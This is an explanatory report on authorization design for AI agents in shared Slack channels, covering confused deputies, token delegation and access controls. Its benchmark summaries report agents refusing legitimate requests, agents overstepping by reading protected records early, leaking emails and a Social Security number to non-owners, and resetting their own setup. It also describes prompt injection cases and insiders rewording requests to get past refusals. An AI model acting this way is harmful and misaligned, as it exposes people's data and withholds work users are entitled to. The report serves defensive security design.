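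Many companies are poorly placed to rely on logs. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every agent action. According to *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026), 39% of the 228 professionals surveyed reported only logging and after-the-fact monitoring as a control on high-impact or sensitive actions. These figures concern what agents do, and a company could approve every action without ever reconsidering who can send the agent requests.

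A useful approval prompt for Priya's agent would appear when somebody adds a colleague to the channel, and would show that the newcomer will be able to search 45,000 of Priya's files. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe such a prompt.

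## How people and documents can steer an agent that has more access than they do

The 420,000 person-file pairs in Priya's channel are potential leaks. A file leaks when someone's words lead the agent to open it with Priya's authority for a person who lacks that authority. Security researchers call a program that does this a confused deputy.

### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls the story nearly true, with only inessential details changed. It went like this:

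1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. Tymshare's programmers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler the right to write to files in its own directory.
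3. SYSX also held the company's billing file.
4. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system saw that the compiler had the right to write there and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when first written, but it became dangerous when the programmers gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

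The obvious fixes don't work well. If the compiler refused every file name in SYSX, it would also block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it kept a list of sensitive files, somebody would have to update the list for each new sensitive file. Hardy traces the problem to the fact that the compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

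Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. Someone with no right to change the billing file would have no such capability to hand over.

### The same parts in Priya's agent

| At Tymshare | In Priya's channel |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
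| The user who names an output file | A colleague who types a question |
| The compiler's right to write in SYSX | The Drive connection through Priya's account |
| The statistics file, which was the reason for that right | The 300 renewal files |
| The billing file | The salary spreadsheet |
| The operating system, which checks the compiler's right | Drive, which checks Priya's permissions |

The compiler had the user's authority available as well as its own, but Priya's agent has only her account in Drive. No instruction could make the agent act with the colleague's permissions, because it has no connection that carries them.

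*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out further differences. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of its input, authority passes through several people and programs, and a harmful request can arrive inside a document. Tymshare's compiler would have made the same mistake every time, so a programmer could have found it with one test. Priya's agent is harder to test because it might decline the salary question but later answer a reworded version.

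Under the formal definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), this happens whenever the agent uses its own permission to reach something the user isn't allowed to reach, even if nobody deceives the agent. The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. By that definition, each of the 420,000 pairs is a potential case.

The definition is a little too wide, since it also covers access that a builder grants on purpose. For example, the Copilot Studio agent that registers people in a database lets them add a record to a system they can't open, as its builder intended. The problem in Priya's channel is that nobody decided her colleagues should have the salary spreadsheet.

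### An innocent request

Suppose a colleague preparing to meet a customer asks the agent for everything the company has on them. The agent searches Priya's files, finds the contract and a confidential memo about a complaint against the customer's account manager, and summarizes both. The colleague has done nothing wrong and may not realize he was not meant to see the memo.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested how well models handle requests that may be honest but that company rules may not allow. Each task had two versions of a simulated company, with the same request, tools and policies. Only the company's records differed, so that the rules allowed the request in one version and forbade it in the other. For instance, an agent might be asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient, which is allowed only if someone has verified that recipient. To pass, a model had to finish the job in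 the permitted version and do no harm in the forbidden one, so a model that always refused or always obeyed would fail.

The best of 11 model configurations, OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the 100 main tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Astra refused or put off 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Neon never took a forbidden action such as making the payment, but in 34.3% of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before finding out whether it was allowed to. Across all the models, such early reads made up 78.3% of the violations, and wrong decisions after gathering enough evidence made up 9.3%.

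Reading protected text too early does less damage than making a wrong payment, particularly if the model then refuses the request. But the text stays in the conversation, and a later question might lead the model to reveal it.

The main scores probably understate how well these models would do on ordinary work, because Zhao and Lin used trial runs to decide which tasks to keep. On 24 other tasks, which they finalized before running any model, Astra passed 93.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.3%. On the 12 of those tasks that restricted what the agent could read, the four models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% without help. When the researchers added a short list of conditions to confirm, without saying whether they were met, every model passed at least 97.2%.

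This is the best evidence that written instructions can help a lot with honest requests. A builder could add such a list in a few minutes, but has to foresee which checks the agent will need. The benchmark also doesn't test instructions hidden in documents, so it doesn't show whether the list would still help against them.

### A deliberate request by an insider

A colleague who suspects the agent can open the salary spreadsheet can ask for it directly, reword the request after a refusal, or claim to have the manager's approval, each of which takes a few seconds.

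In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let 20 AI researchers try tactics like these on AI agents over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with an email account and a presence on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

One researcher asked an agent he didn't own for a list of recent emails, saying the request was urgent. The agent sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it sent the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent, which managed an invented owner's mailbox, refused to give out the Social Security number in one of the owner's emails. When asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details. A permission check on the mailbox would have treated the request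 for the number and the request for the whole email alike.

People without authority could also cause damage. A researcher asked one agent to delete an email in which she had told it a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, and she agreed. The reset left the email on the provider's server but cut the agent off from its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software.

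Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures occur rather than measure how often. The agents could run any command on their machines, and the software was at an early stage. Both email disclosures came from agents using the open model Kimi K2.5. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 also did most of what non-owners asked, such as listing and transferring files, though they refused to hand over their own configuration files.

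*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well an agent protects private data when people keep asking for it. In one test, a model guards a resource such as a salary database and has to answer authorized users while refusing everyone else, including people who falsely claim authorization. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol ended at 99.9, partly by being unhelpful, since it scored only 60.4 for answering authorized users. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for answering authorized users, so a model can do well at both. Even a model that scores 98 may leak data to an insider who can keep asking for months.

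An approval prompt won't stop an insider who can approve the request himself. Girouard, in *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, describes a demonstration at Keycard, a company that sells identity software for agents. A colleague approved deleting an item in a work-tracking tool, but Keycard's system blocked it because he didn't have permission to delete the item. The approval step in the underlying agent software would have accepted approval from anyone in the Slack channel.

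### Text planted in a document or message

In prompt injection, a model takes instructions from text it was only supposed to read. Someone without access to the agent can steer it this way by getting text into something it will read, such as an email, a shared file or a web form.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes one such case. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only asked for a summary. The second agent calls the payment system with a valid credential. The payment system can verify who is calling but cannot detect that an email prompted the call.

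Messages in a Slack channel can contain planted instructions. Girouard's demonstration agent reads up to 200 earlier messages from a thread before it answers a question, and anyone in the channel could have written them. Someone can plant an instruction today that takes effect next week, when a colleague asks something harmless. The colleague's request starts the run, so an investigator who looked only at the requester's name would suspect the wrong person.

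Security researchers have found this weakness in widely used products. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) summarizes several cases from 2025. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an outsider's email could cause the assistant to collect the recipient's data and send it out, even if the recipient never opened the email. Microsoft has since fixed that flaw. In Salesforce's Agentforce, text submitted through a public form could sit in a customer record until an employee asked the agent about it. In both products, the agent used the employee's own permissions, so running it under an end-user account did not prevent the theft.

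### What end-user accounts prevent

| How it happens | With Priya's account | With the requester's account |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent request | The requester may receive any of Priya's 40,000 files | Drive refuses files the requester can't open |
| Insider | The insider can keep rewording the request until the agent complies | Drive refuses those files however the insider words the request |
| Planted text | The text can direct the agent to anything Priya can open | The text can direct the agent to anything the requester can open |

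The same applies to changes and deletions, as far as the platform and the token allow them.

End-user accounts work well against the first two, as long as Drive's permissions match what the company wants. But some rules don't appear in source permissions. An accounts clerk may be able to open every supplier's bank details in the finance system, but under company policy is supposed to do so only after someone has verified the supplier. An agent that signs in as the clerk could open them before that verification.

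When an agent runs under the end user's account, the damage planted text can do depends on who is using the agent. It could expose very little if an intern asks the question, but may well expose more through the finance director's account than through Priya's. A service account limited to the renewals folder would expose the same 300 files whoever asked. End-user accounts also let an insider whom Drive has refused access plant an instruction and wait for a senior colleague to use the agent.

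*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why permission checks alone can't prevent documents from misusing an agent's access. When a user asks for something beyond her rights, the software can look up those rights and block the call. When a document has prompted the call, no access list is enough, because the software would need to know which text caused it. If a finance director asks her agent to email the payroll file to an auditor, the call may be legitimate. If a planted message causes the same call during her session, a permission check can't distinguish the two, because the account, action and file are the same.

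### Leaving the decision to the model

If everyone shares one account, the connected system can't tell requesters apart. The model may be the only component that could, but it often lacks the necessary information. Siu and colleagues examined four open-source agent platforms, OpenClaw and three related systems, and found that none gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do. OpenClaw's developers have a reasonable defence, since their security policy assumes an assistant with one trusted operator, but that assumption no longer holds when a company puts such an agent in a channel of 60 people.

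The study then measured what models do when they get this information, using 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair made the same request, but the correct response differed because either the user's rights or a document's author differed. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the permitted request and not the forbidden one.

| What the ten models had | Average share of pairs passed |
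|---|---|
| The request and the document only | 5.8% |
| Also the user's rights and a verified author for each document | 49% |
| Also a perfect check that blocked every forbidden call | 63% |

The first figure is low by design, because without the extra information the two halves of a pair look identical to the model. The more informative result is that, in this situation, the models carried out both requests, including the forbidden one, in 55% of pairs.

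More than a third of the pairs failed even with the perfect check, because the models often didn't do work that was allowed. Some refused on the grounds that the data was sensitive, for example because it came from HR, regardless of whether the user was entitled to it. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But if a shared agent keeps refusing legitimate requests, its builder has a reason to loosen the instructions, and on a shared account those instructions may be the only thing keeping colleagues out of the other 39,700 files.

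### An answer that the whole channel can read

An agent can also expose information to other people when the requester does have access. If a sales director asks in a channel about a customer's discount and the agent uses the director's account to find it, an intern who isn't allowed to open the contract can still read the answer there.

Checking the requester's permissions doesn't stop an agent from showing a restricted file's contents to others in a channel, because reading the file and posting the answer are separate actions in separate systems. Drive has no record of who is in the channel, and Slack has no record that the text came from a restricted file. Kolhe, who works on AI agents at Okta, explains that OAuth developed around applications that show data to the person who authorized access. An agent in a channel shows the data to everyone there.

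Kolhe illustrates the problem with a finance chief's agent that reveals the chief executive's salary to a channel after a junior analyst asks about the pay budget. The example combines two faults. The agent runs on the finance chief's login, so it can fetch a salary that it couldn't have fetched on the analyst's. It also replies in a channel the analyst can read, so if the finance chief had asked the question, checking the requester's access wouldn't have kept the salary from the analyst.

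Kolhe proposes that the software first work out which files every member of the channel may open, then retrieve only those. This would protect the contract, but if 11 of the 12 people in Priya's channel can open the renewals folder and one intern can't, the agent can no longer answer any questions about renewals there. Each new member can only reduce what the agent may say, so large channels would probably get the least use out of it.

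Girouard suggests fetching the data with the requester's permissions, then checking the channel's members just before posting. If anyone in the channel isn't allowed to see the answer, the agent sends it to the requester privately, so the director would still get it. But the software has to match every Slack member to an account in Drive and every other connected system, and keep up as people come and go. Girouard says Keycard hasn't built a complete version, and has yet to see a vendor demonstrate one in a channel whose membership is changing. Even a perfect check at the moment of posting wouldn't stop people who join later from reading the answer in the channel's history.

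Slack's limits on its own search results come closest to a working audience check, but they cover only what is in Slack.

An agent's memory makes the problem harder, because the agent can repeat information without fetching it again. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act for one person in several groups and keep memory and files between conversations. In 96 of the 208 scenarios, someone's membership or role, or the groups themselves, changed shortly before the test. OpenClaw running Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.67% of the legitimate tasks but disclosed protected information in 29.33% of the scenarios. With Qwen 3.8 Max, it completed 96.15% and disclosed in 47.12%. Every scenario included some form of attack, so disclosure rates should be much lower in an ordinary office. Still, the results show that an agent can complete nearly all its legitimate tasks and often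 fail to keep one group's information from another. *MuPPET* (2026) examines a similar risk within a single group chat, where an assistant remembers one member's background while answering in front of everyone.

Something similar could happen in Priya's channel even if every requester used an end-user account. The director asks about the discount, and the agent reads the whole contract to find it. Later, the intern asks in the same thread what else the contract says. If the contract's text is still in the conversation, the agent can answer without calling Drive, so Drive never checks the intern's permissions.

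## Should an agent act as the user, as itself, or only where both are allowed?

Vendors disagree about whose permissions should limit an agent. It can act as the user, with the requester's permissions, or as itself, with the permissions an administrator gave its own account. The software can also apply both limits, allowing an action only if both the agent and the requester have permission to take it. No one in this debate defends Priya's current setup, in which everyone borrows her login.

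### The case for acting as the user

A company has already decided who may open what, often file by file over many years. If the agent signs in as the requester, those decisions apply to the agent too, and when the company removes a person's access, the agent also loses that access when acting for them. The company doesn't have to design a second set of permissions and keep it consistent with the first.

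The argument is appealing in large part because it relies on checks that Drive and GitHub already perform. Slack's own GitHub integration uses each person's GitHub token, and its Jira and Asana apps work the same way, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026). Tenable is a security company that examined Anthropic's agent for Slack soon after the agent launched.

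The main objection is that the agent gets all of the user's access. WorkOS's *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a senior engineer who asks an agent to "clean up old resources" and loses a copy of the production database. The example seems hypothetical, and WorkOS sells login and access software, but the OpenClaw agent that deleted its user's emails did much the same thing. An employer gives an engineer broad access partly because it trusts her judgment, which is a poor reason to give the same access to software that may misread her request or follow instructions planted in a document.

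The design also requires a user, so an unattended run depends on a saved token, and if several people are directing the same work, the platform has to choose one of them as the user.

### Anthropic's case for acting as itself

On 24 June 2026, the day after it launched Claude Tag, Anthropic published its argument for giving an agent its own identity. When Claude works in a Slack channel, it posts as the Claude app, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, and queries a data warehouse through a service account.

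Anthropic begins by saying that the length of task an agent can reliably finish alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and that agents now schedule their own work and respond to events after the requester has logged off. This is a good reason not to depend on a live sign-in, but an agent can work unattended without its own account. Glean's agents, for example, run overnight on a token that a person granted earlier.

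The stronger argument is that several people may direct the same task. Anthropic describes three engineers and a product manager debugging in one channel. One of them starts the task, another redirects it, and no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to use. If Claude switched to the permissions of whoever wrote last, it might be able to open a log for one message but not for the next. With its own account, its access stays the same throughout. But many requests in a channel are single questions from one person, and for those the software could use that person's permissions.

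Anthropic also says that nobody can reach a colleague's private documents through a shared channel, because Claude holds no personal credentials there. Whether that holds depends on which account the administrator used to connect each service. According to Tenable, when a connector such as Google Drive uses OAuth, Claude reuses the login of the administrator who connected it. If she signed in with her everyday account, people in the channel can reach her files through Claude. The dedicated Google user that Anthropic recommends would prevent this.

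Finally, an administrator can revoke a single identity to end Claude's access everywhere Claude used it, which is much easier than checking dozens of employees' accounts. Anthropic gives each private channel a separate identity, while a workspace's public channels share one, so an administrator can shut Claude out of the legal team's systems without stopping it elsewhere.

One benefit, according to Tenable, is that people can't bring their own privileges into the channel. An engineer who is allowed to delete a production database can't do it through Claude unless an administrator has given Claude that permission too.

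Anthropic concedes that a channel member without access to a repository can have Claude read it. Limiting Claude to what the least-privileged member may see would prevent this, but Anthropic's advice to grant generous access from the start makes that limit harder to keep.

### The critics and what they sell

Three of the critics who responded that summer have a commercial interest, since they work for companies that sell a remedy. But they agree with Anthropic's documentation on the main point, that Claude doesn't check the requester's own permissions.

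Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* accepts that an agent should have a separate identity. But Curity, which sells access-control software, objects that Anthropic's approach keeps service accounts valid between tasks and leaves the administrator's settings in force until someone changes them. It also objects that no system checks, when the agent acts, whether the user should be able to cause that action at that moment. Curity would rather issue credentials for one task and let them expire.

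Dern (2026) illustrates the objection in *Claude Tag*. Dern works in product marketing at Oasis Security, which sells software for managing the accounts that programs use. In her example, a marketer joins a private Slack channel for the launch of a billing feature. An administrator has connected the channel to the analytics warehouse and two code repositories, none of which the marketer is allowed to open. She asks Claude how many enterprise accounts signed up last week, and Claude tells her. She could also ask for the source code, including any access keys that programmers had left in it. After the launch, people stop using the channel, but she is still a member and the connections still work. Dern concludes that inviting someone to a Slack channel now also grants them access.

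After the invitation, the marketer's own account still can't open the warehouse, but she can get its contents by asking Claude. Tenable, which describes an ongoing partnership with Anthropic, is right about her account when it says that an invitation gives the new member no new permissions, because the administrator has already fixed what Claude can reach. But it also quotes a warning from Anthropic that the rule for joining a public channel becomes "the effective access control" for whatever Claude can reach there. Dern's description is more useful for deciding whom to invite.

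Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls the problem "authorization laundering" and points out that it covers actions as well as reading. A product manager could have Claude reverse a software release that she isn't allowed to reverse herself, if the channel's connections allow it. The Cloud Security Alliance published the article, but Borah works at Akto, an agent-security company, and the same text appears on Akto's blog.

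None of the three reports an incident, so their articles explain how the design can fail but not how often it does. The commercial interest is most visible in the remedies. Dern argues that a company will run agents from several vendors and needs one view of them all, which is probably true, but Oasis sells a product that provides that view.

### Whose name goes in the log

When an agent acts as the user, the connected system's log shows the user's name. According to WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026), the entry looks the same whether the action was taken by the person, an agent, a script or someone using the person's stolen session. An employee whose name appears beside a deleted folder may have no way to show that she didn't delete it herself.

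When the agent acts as itself, the log shows the agent but not the requester. Borah says that Anthropic's own log ties each task to the person who asked, but Anthropic's documentation from December 2026 states that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked".

When Claude acts through its own account, an investigator can still often find out who asked it to. Each of Claude's pull requests links to the Slack thread it came from, and an administrator can see which member created a scheduled job. On the Enterprise plan, a company that has turned on Anthropic's Compliance API can read transcripts of Claude's sessions, including the prompts and the calls to other systems. Without transcripts, an investigator who sees in Drive's log that Claude opened a contract at 10:42 would have to look for a Slack thread from about that time.

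Anthropic said in June that it records every network call Claude makes with a company's credentials. Its documentation now describes the export of those records as best effort and warns that a missing entry doesn't prove Claude made no request. The connected system's own log is therefore a better place to start checking what Claude did.

An agent that acts as itself may still share an identity with other agents. Microsoft says that in Foundry, its service for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity. A log entry under that identity doesn't show which agent acted. An agent gets its own identity when its developer publishes it, and someone then has to assign its permissions again.

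Under Anthropic's design, the administrator who connected the system authorized the action in advance for everyone who would ever be in the channel, so nobody decided whether the marketer should get an answer. If her question later causes trouble, even a full transcript will show the company only that she asked it.

### Allowing only what both may do

The combined rule, which WorkOS calls the intersection rule, adds that decision. The agent may take an action only if both the agent and the requester are allowed to take it.

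WorkOS gives the example of a manager who asks a support agent about a customer. The manager may read and update support tickets, read customer records and billing summaries, and use the administration panel. The agent's role covers only tickets and customer records, so it can't open billing summaries or the administration panel even when it acts for her.

Suppose Priya's company gives her agent a service account with the 300 renewal files. A colleague on the team can open 5,000 files, including those 300. The intern can open 1,000, none of them in the renewals folder. The agent could then open these numbers of files:

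| Requester | Acting as the user | Acting as itself | Only what both may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 5,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Intern | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Priya | 40,000 | 300 | 300 |

Neither limit can replace the other, because the requester's limit keeps the intern out of the contracts, while the agent's limit keeps a mistaken or manipulated agent out of Priya's other 39,700 files.

SharePoint already limits delegated tokens to what both the user and the agent are allowed to do. Most agents that act as the user follow a loose version of this rule, since a token's scope removes some of what the user could do alone. But a typical Drive scope doesn't restrict which of the user's files the agent can reach, so the scope excludes very little.

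To check the requester's permissions, the platform must know who is asking and which account that person has in every connected system. Tenable found no link in Claude Tag between the person who types in Slack and that person's rights in other systems. A company would have to build that link and keep it accurate.

The rule that both the user and the agent must have permission also blocks access that a company deliberately grants through an agent. Under a strict version, the Copilot Studio registration agent would refuse everyone it was built to serve, unless the company made an exception to let it act as itself. This makes the rule a bad default for a narrow form, though it is a good one for a file store.

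WorkOS oversells the rule as the primary defence against the confused deputy problem. In its example, a planted instruction to send out customer records fails because the agent's role doesn't give it access to those records. If the role did, and the requester could open them too, the rule would allow the agent to read them.

Checking the requester's permissions is worth the effort when people have different access rights. If everyone in Priya's channel could already open the renewals folder, and nobody else could join the channel, checking only the service account's permissions would give the same result with much less work.

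### How a token can carry two identities

To apply the rule, a connected system has to identify both the agent and the requester. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, provides a way to do this. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the program receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the user. In delegation, it keeps its own identity, and the token records that it is acting for somebody else.

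For a question in Priya's channel, delegation would work like this:

1. The platform sends the company's authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents the colleague who asked, and the actor token represents the agent.
2. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides, under the company's policy, whether this agent may act for this person. The colleague's token can include a field listing who may do so.
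3. The server issues a new token for one target system, usually with a short life. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts a minute.
4. The target system reads both identities from the token and decides whether to allow the call.

The new token would contain fields like these:

| Field | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The colleague | The person for whom the agent acts |
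| act | The renewals agent | The program that is acting |
| aud | The file store | The only system that should accept the token |
| scope | Read files | The kinds of action it permits |
| exp | One minute from now | When it stops working |

Developers can lose the agent's identity by leaving one parameter, the actor token, out of a token request. According to Jones and colleagues, delegation is impossible if the request contains only a subject token. WorkOS describes a token with the user as subject and the agent as actor, but its sample request has no actor token. A developer who copied that request could end up with impersonation and a log that shows only the user.

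A token that identifies both the colleague and the agent doesn't by itself limit access to files both may open. The file store still has to check both the colleague's permissions and the agent's. If it checks only the colleague's, the agent is acting as the user again, although the log can show both identities.

Another limit appears when one agent passes a request to another. The standard lets a token list earlier actors, but the receiving system must ignore them when deciding on access. If Priya's agent passed a question to a finance agent, the finance system would consider only the colleague and the finance agent. Priya's agent would be listed only as history, so its narrow role would not restrict access unless the authorization server had also narrowed the token.

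*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version with three tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two and can set an expiry time and limit what the agent may do. A service can verify all three before it grants access.

The agent's token can also describe what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens a record that includes a specialist's video, which the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the token had included this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. The paper proposes a design and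 reports no trial of it.

### Drafts for a standard

Several groups are working through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, to settle how tokens should represent agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft, comes from employees of six companies, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. Under the draft, an access token contains the agent's identifier and, when the agent acts for someone, that person's identifier too. The connected system must use both to decide whether to allow access. The draft doesn't require both the agent and the person to have permission, so a system could follow it without applying the combined rule.

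The draft would require audit records to include the agent, the person it acted for, if any, the item, the action and the decision. That would address WorkOS's complaint about logs that show only the user and Borah's about logs that show only Claude.

An IETF working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, according to the IETF's record. It is further along than most rivals, but it is still unfinished and is not a standard.

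Other drafts overlap with it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards provide the pieces but no consistent way to represent an agent across different kinds of token. Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, tries to use only existing fields. Dissanayaka and Senarath's (2025) IETF draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have let software identify the agent when asking a user for consent, but it expired in February 2026. A company that wants tokens with both identities today can build on the 2020 standard, but it can't assume that every service it connects will support them.

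### Scheduled runs under the combined rule

The combined rule needs a requester's permissions, but nobody asks for the list of expiring contracts that Priya's agent posts every Monday.

When an agent works unattended, the usual approach is to check only the permissions assigned to the agent, not the requester's. Microsoft's Foundry does this. Kasselman and colleagues describe a separate process for an agent that needs access on its own behalf, and even WorkOS recommends that an autonomous agent sign in as itself.

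This can leave a loophole if scheduled runs use only the agent's permissions. Suppose the agent refuses to tell the intern about a discount because he isn't allowed to open the contract. He could instead ask it to post a list of discounts in the channel every Monday, and he would get the answer a few days later.

The platform could close the loophole by treating the schedule's creator as the requester and checking that person's current permissions at each run. The intern's schedule would then return nothing. But if Priya created the Monday list and then moved to finance, it would stop when she lost access to the folder, although her old team still needed the list. A colleague who still had access would have to take it over, which is a nuisance but makes someone decide whether the list should continue.

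Runs that start with an event are harder to scope. The platform can check the permissions of the person who set up the trigger, but an outsider whose email starts the run may have no account in the company's systems.

### Channels where people have different access

The combined rule, as WorkOS states it, checks the permissions of the agent and the requester, but not those of the other people who can read the answer. So when the sales director asks about a discount in the channel, the intern still sees the reply.

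A company could extend the rule to require that every reader have permission too, which is in effect what Kolhe proposes. This has the same drawback as before, because one intern without access would reduce the files the agent can use from 300 to none, even when the director asks. Girouard suggests sending the answer privately, which keeps the agent useful but loses the shared discussion that was the reason for putting the agent in a channel.

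When several people give instructions in one thread, a colleague may start a task that the intern then changes. If the software applies only the colleague's permissions, the intern can direct work beyond his own access. If it requires everyone who has given an instruction to have permission, anyone without it can halt the task by joining in. Anthropic's argument about multiple requesters therefore still counts against the combined rule, even though the rule solves the repository problem that Anthropic concedes.

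### Claude starts to use requesters' own connectors

Anthropic has partly moved away from its original design. In June it announced plans for user-level checks, under which Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. It also planned to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. Tenable describes these as options that companies will be able to add, not as a replacement for Claude's own identity.

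In July 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that the connectors on a person's own Claude account never applied in channels. By September, a limited number of organizations could use them there, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*. The December version, *Personal connectors*, states that they are on for every organization on the Team plan and that no setting turns them off across an organization.

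If someone asks Claude in a channel to find a free half hour in her calendar, Claude shows her a prompt that nobody else can see. She can refuse, allow Claude to use her calendar, or allow it but review each result before Claude posts it. If she allows it, Claude works with her permissions, and Anthropic says the work is recorded under her name. Claude can't use her calendar for a colleague who makes the same request in the thread. Scheduled jobs never use anyone's personal connectors.

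This handles mixed audiences better than checking only the requester, because she can read the answer before others in the channel see it. If she chooses not to review everything, Claude still holds back results that a screen flags as sensitive, such as salary data or legal advice. But the screen doesn't check whether other members have the same access she does, and in a channel of 60 people, she may not know either. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require a review every time.

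Claude also does the detailed work in a session that only she can open. If the director used his own Drive connector to look up a discount, the intern could read the posted answer, but a later question in the thread presumably wouldn't expose the rest of the contract. The protection against other people's messages is weaker. Anthropic says Claude treats them as information, not instructions, while it works with someone's connectors. That depends at least partly on the model telling the two apart.

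Personal connectors differ from the combined rule because they add the requester's access to the channel's. For a single task, Claude can use both the requester's connectors and those an administrator attached to the channel, so it can reach everything that either may open (A ∪ R in the notation above). The combined rule would allow only what both may open (A ∩ R). If the channel's Drive account held the 300 renewal files, the intern could get answers from those and his own 1,000, for a total of 1,300 files, while the combined rule would give him access to none.

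The planned user-level checks would keep the intern out of those 300 files, but Anthropic's documentation at the start of December still described access in channels as the same for everyone who asks. For now, a company can keep the intern out of the renewals folder only by keeping him out of the channel or the folder out of Claude's account.

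## Ways to narrow an agent's access, and what each leaves open

A company can restrict what an agent's account can do, block some of its requests at the platform, require approval for some actions and limit how long its credentials last. It can also limit who can instruct the agent, and prepare to undo mistakes. Each control leaves different risks. A read-only account, for example, prevents deletions but doesn't stop anyone from reading a salary spreadsheet through the agent.

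### A dedicated account for each service

Anthropic advises administrators to create a separate account for Claude in every tool, instead of reusing a person's login or a shared bot key. Datadog and Snowflake offer service accounts, which an administrator can limit to one project or a read-only role. Linear and Asana don't offer them on most plans, so the company has to create an ordinary user for the agent and presumably pay for another seat. In Microsoft's cloud, an administrator can give an agent a role on a single resource.

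Anthropic recommends read-only access for documents, data warehouses, monitoring and sales tools, and read and write access for code and issue trackers. It describes connecting many systems read-only as a different decision from granting write access anywhere. That distinction makes sense for limiting damage, but less so for preventing leaks, because each new read-only system adds to what people in the channel can learn.

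An account with narrow access is the strongest of these controls because the connected system enforces the limits. Drive won't open a file that nobody has shared with the account, whether the request comes from a curious colleague, a planted instruction or someone who stole the token. But everyone in the agent's audience still shares the account's access, which grows when someone shares another folder with it.

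Microsoft's block list for agents leaves out some dangerous permissions and some powerful administrator roles. Microsoft doesn't allow an agent to be a Global Administrator, but it does allow one to be a SharePoint or Exchange Administrator, roles that most companies would hesitate to give a new employee.

Anthropic tells administrators who use domain-wide delegation to restrict it to the agent's own user, but Google's scopes can't limit delegation to one user. Giving the agent a dedicated user account that signs in directly avoids the problem.

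### Limits on hosts, paths and methods

Claude's requests to other systems pass through a proxy that Anthropic runs between the agent and the outside world. By default, the proxy blocks requests to any server that an administrator hasn't listed, so an attacker who plants an instruction in a document can't simply have Claude send the text to their own server.

An administrator can also restrict a credential by path, the part of the web address that identifies what the request concerns, and by method, the word at the start of a web request that indicates the type of action. Anthropic's example is to allow GET, which normally reads, but not DELETE. In Drive, the methods correspond to these actions:

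| Method | What it can do in Drive |
|---|---|
| GET | Search for files and download them |
| POST | Create files, and share existing ones |
| PATCH | Overwrite or rename a file, or move it to the trash |
| DELETE | Delete a file permanently, or empty the trash |

Blocking only DELETE requests would stop the purge but still let Claude overwrite a signed contract with the wrong PDF or share the contract with an outside address. Allowing only GET requests would prevent all three, but it would also stop Claude from updating the renewals tracker.

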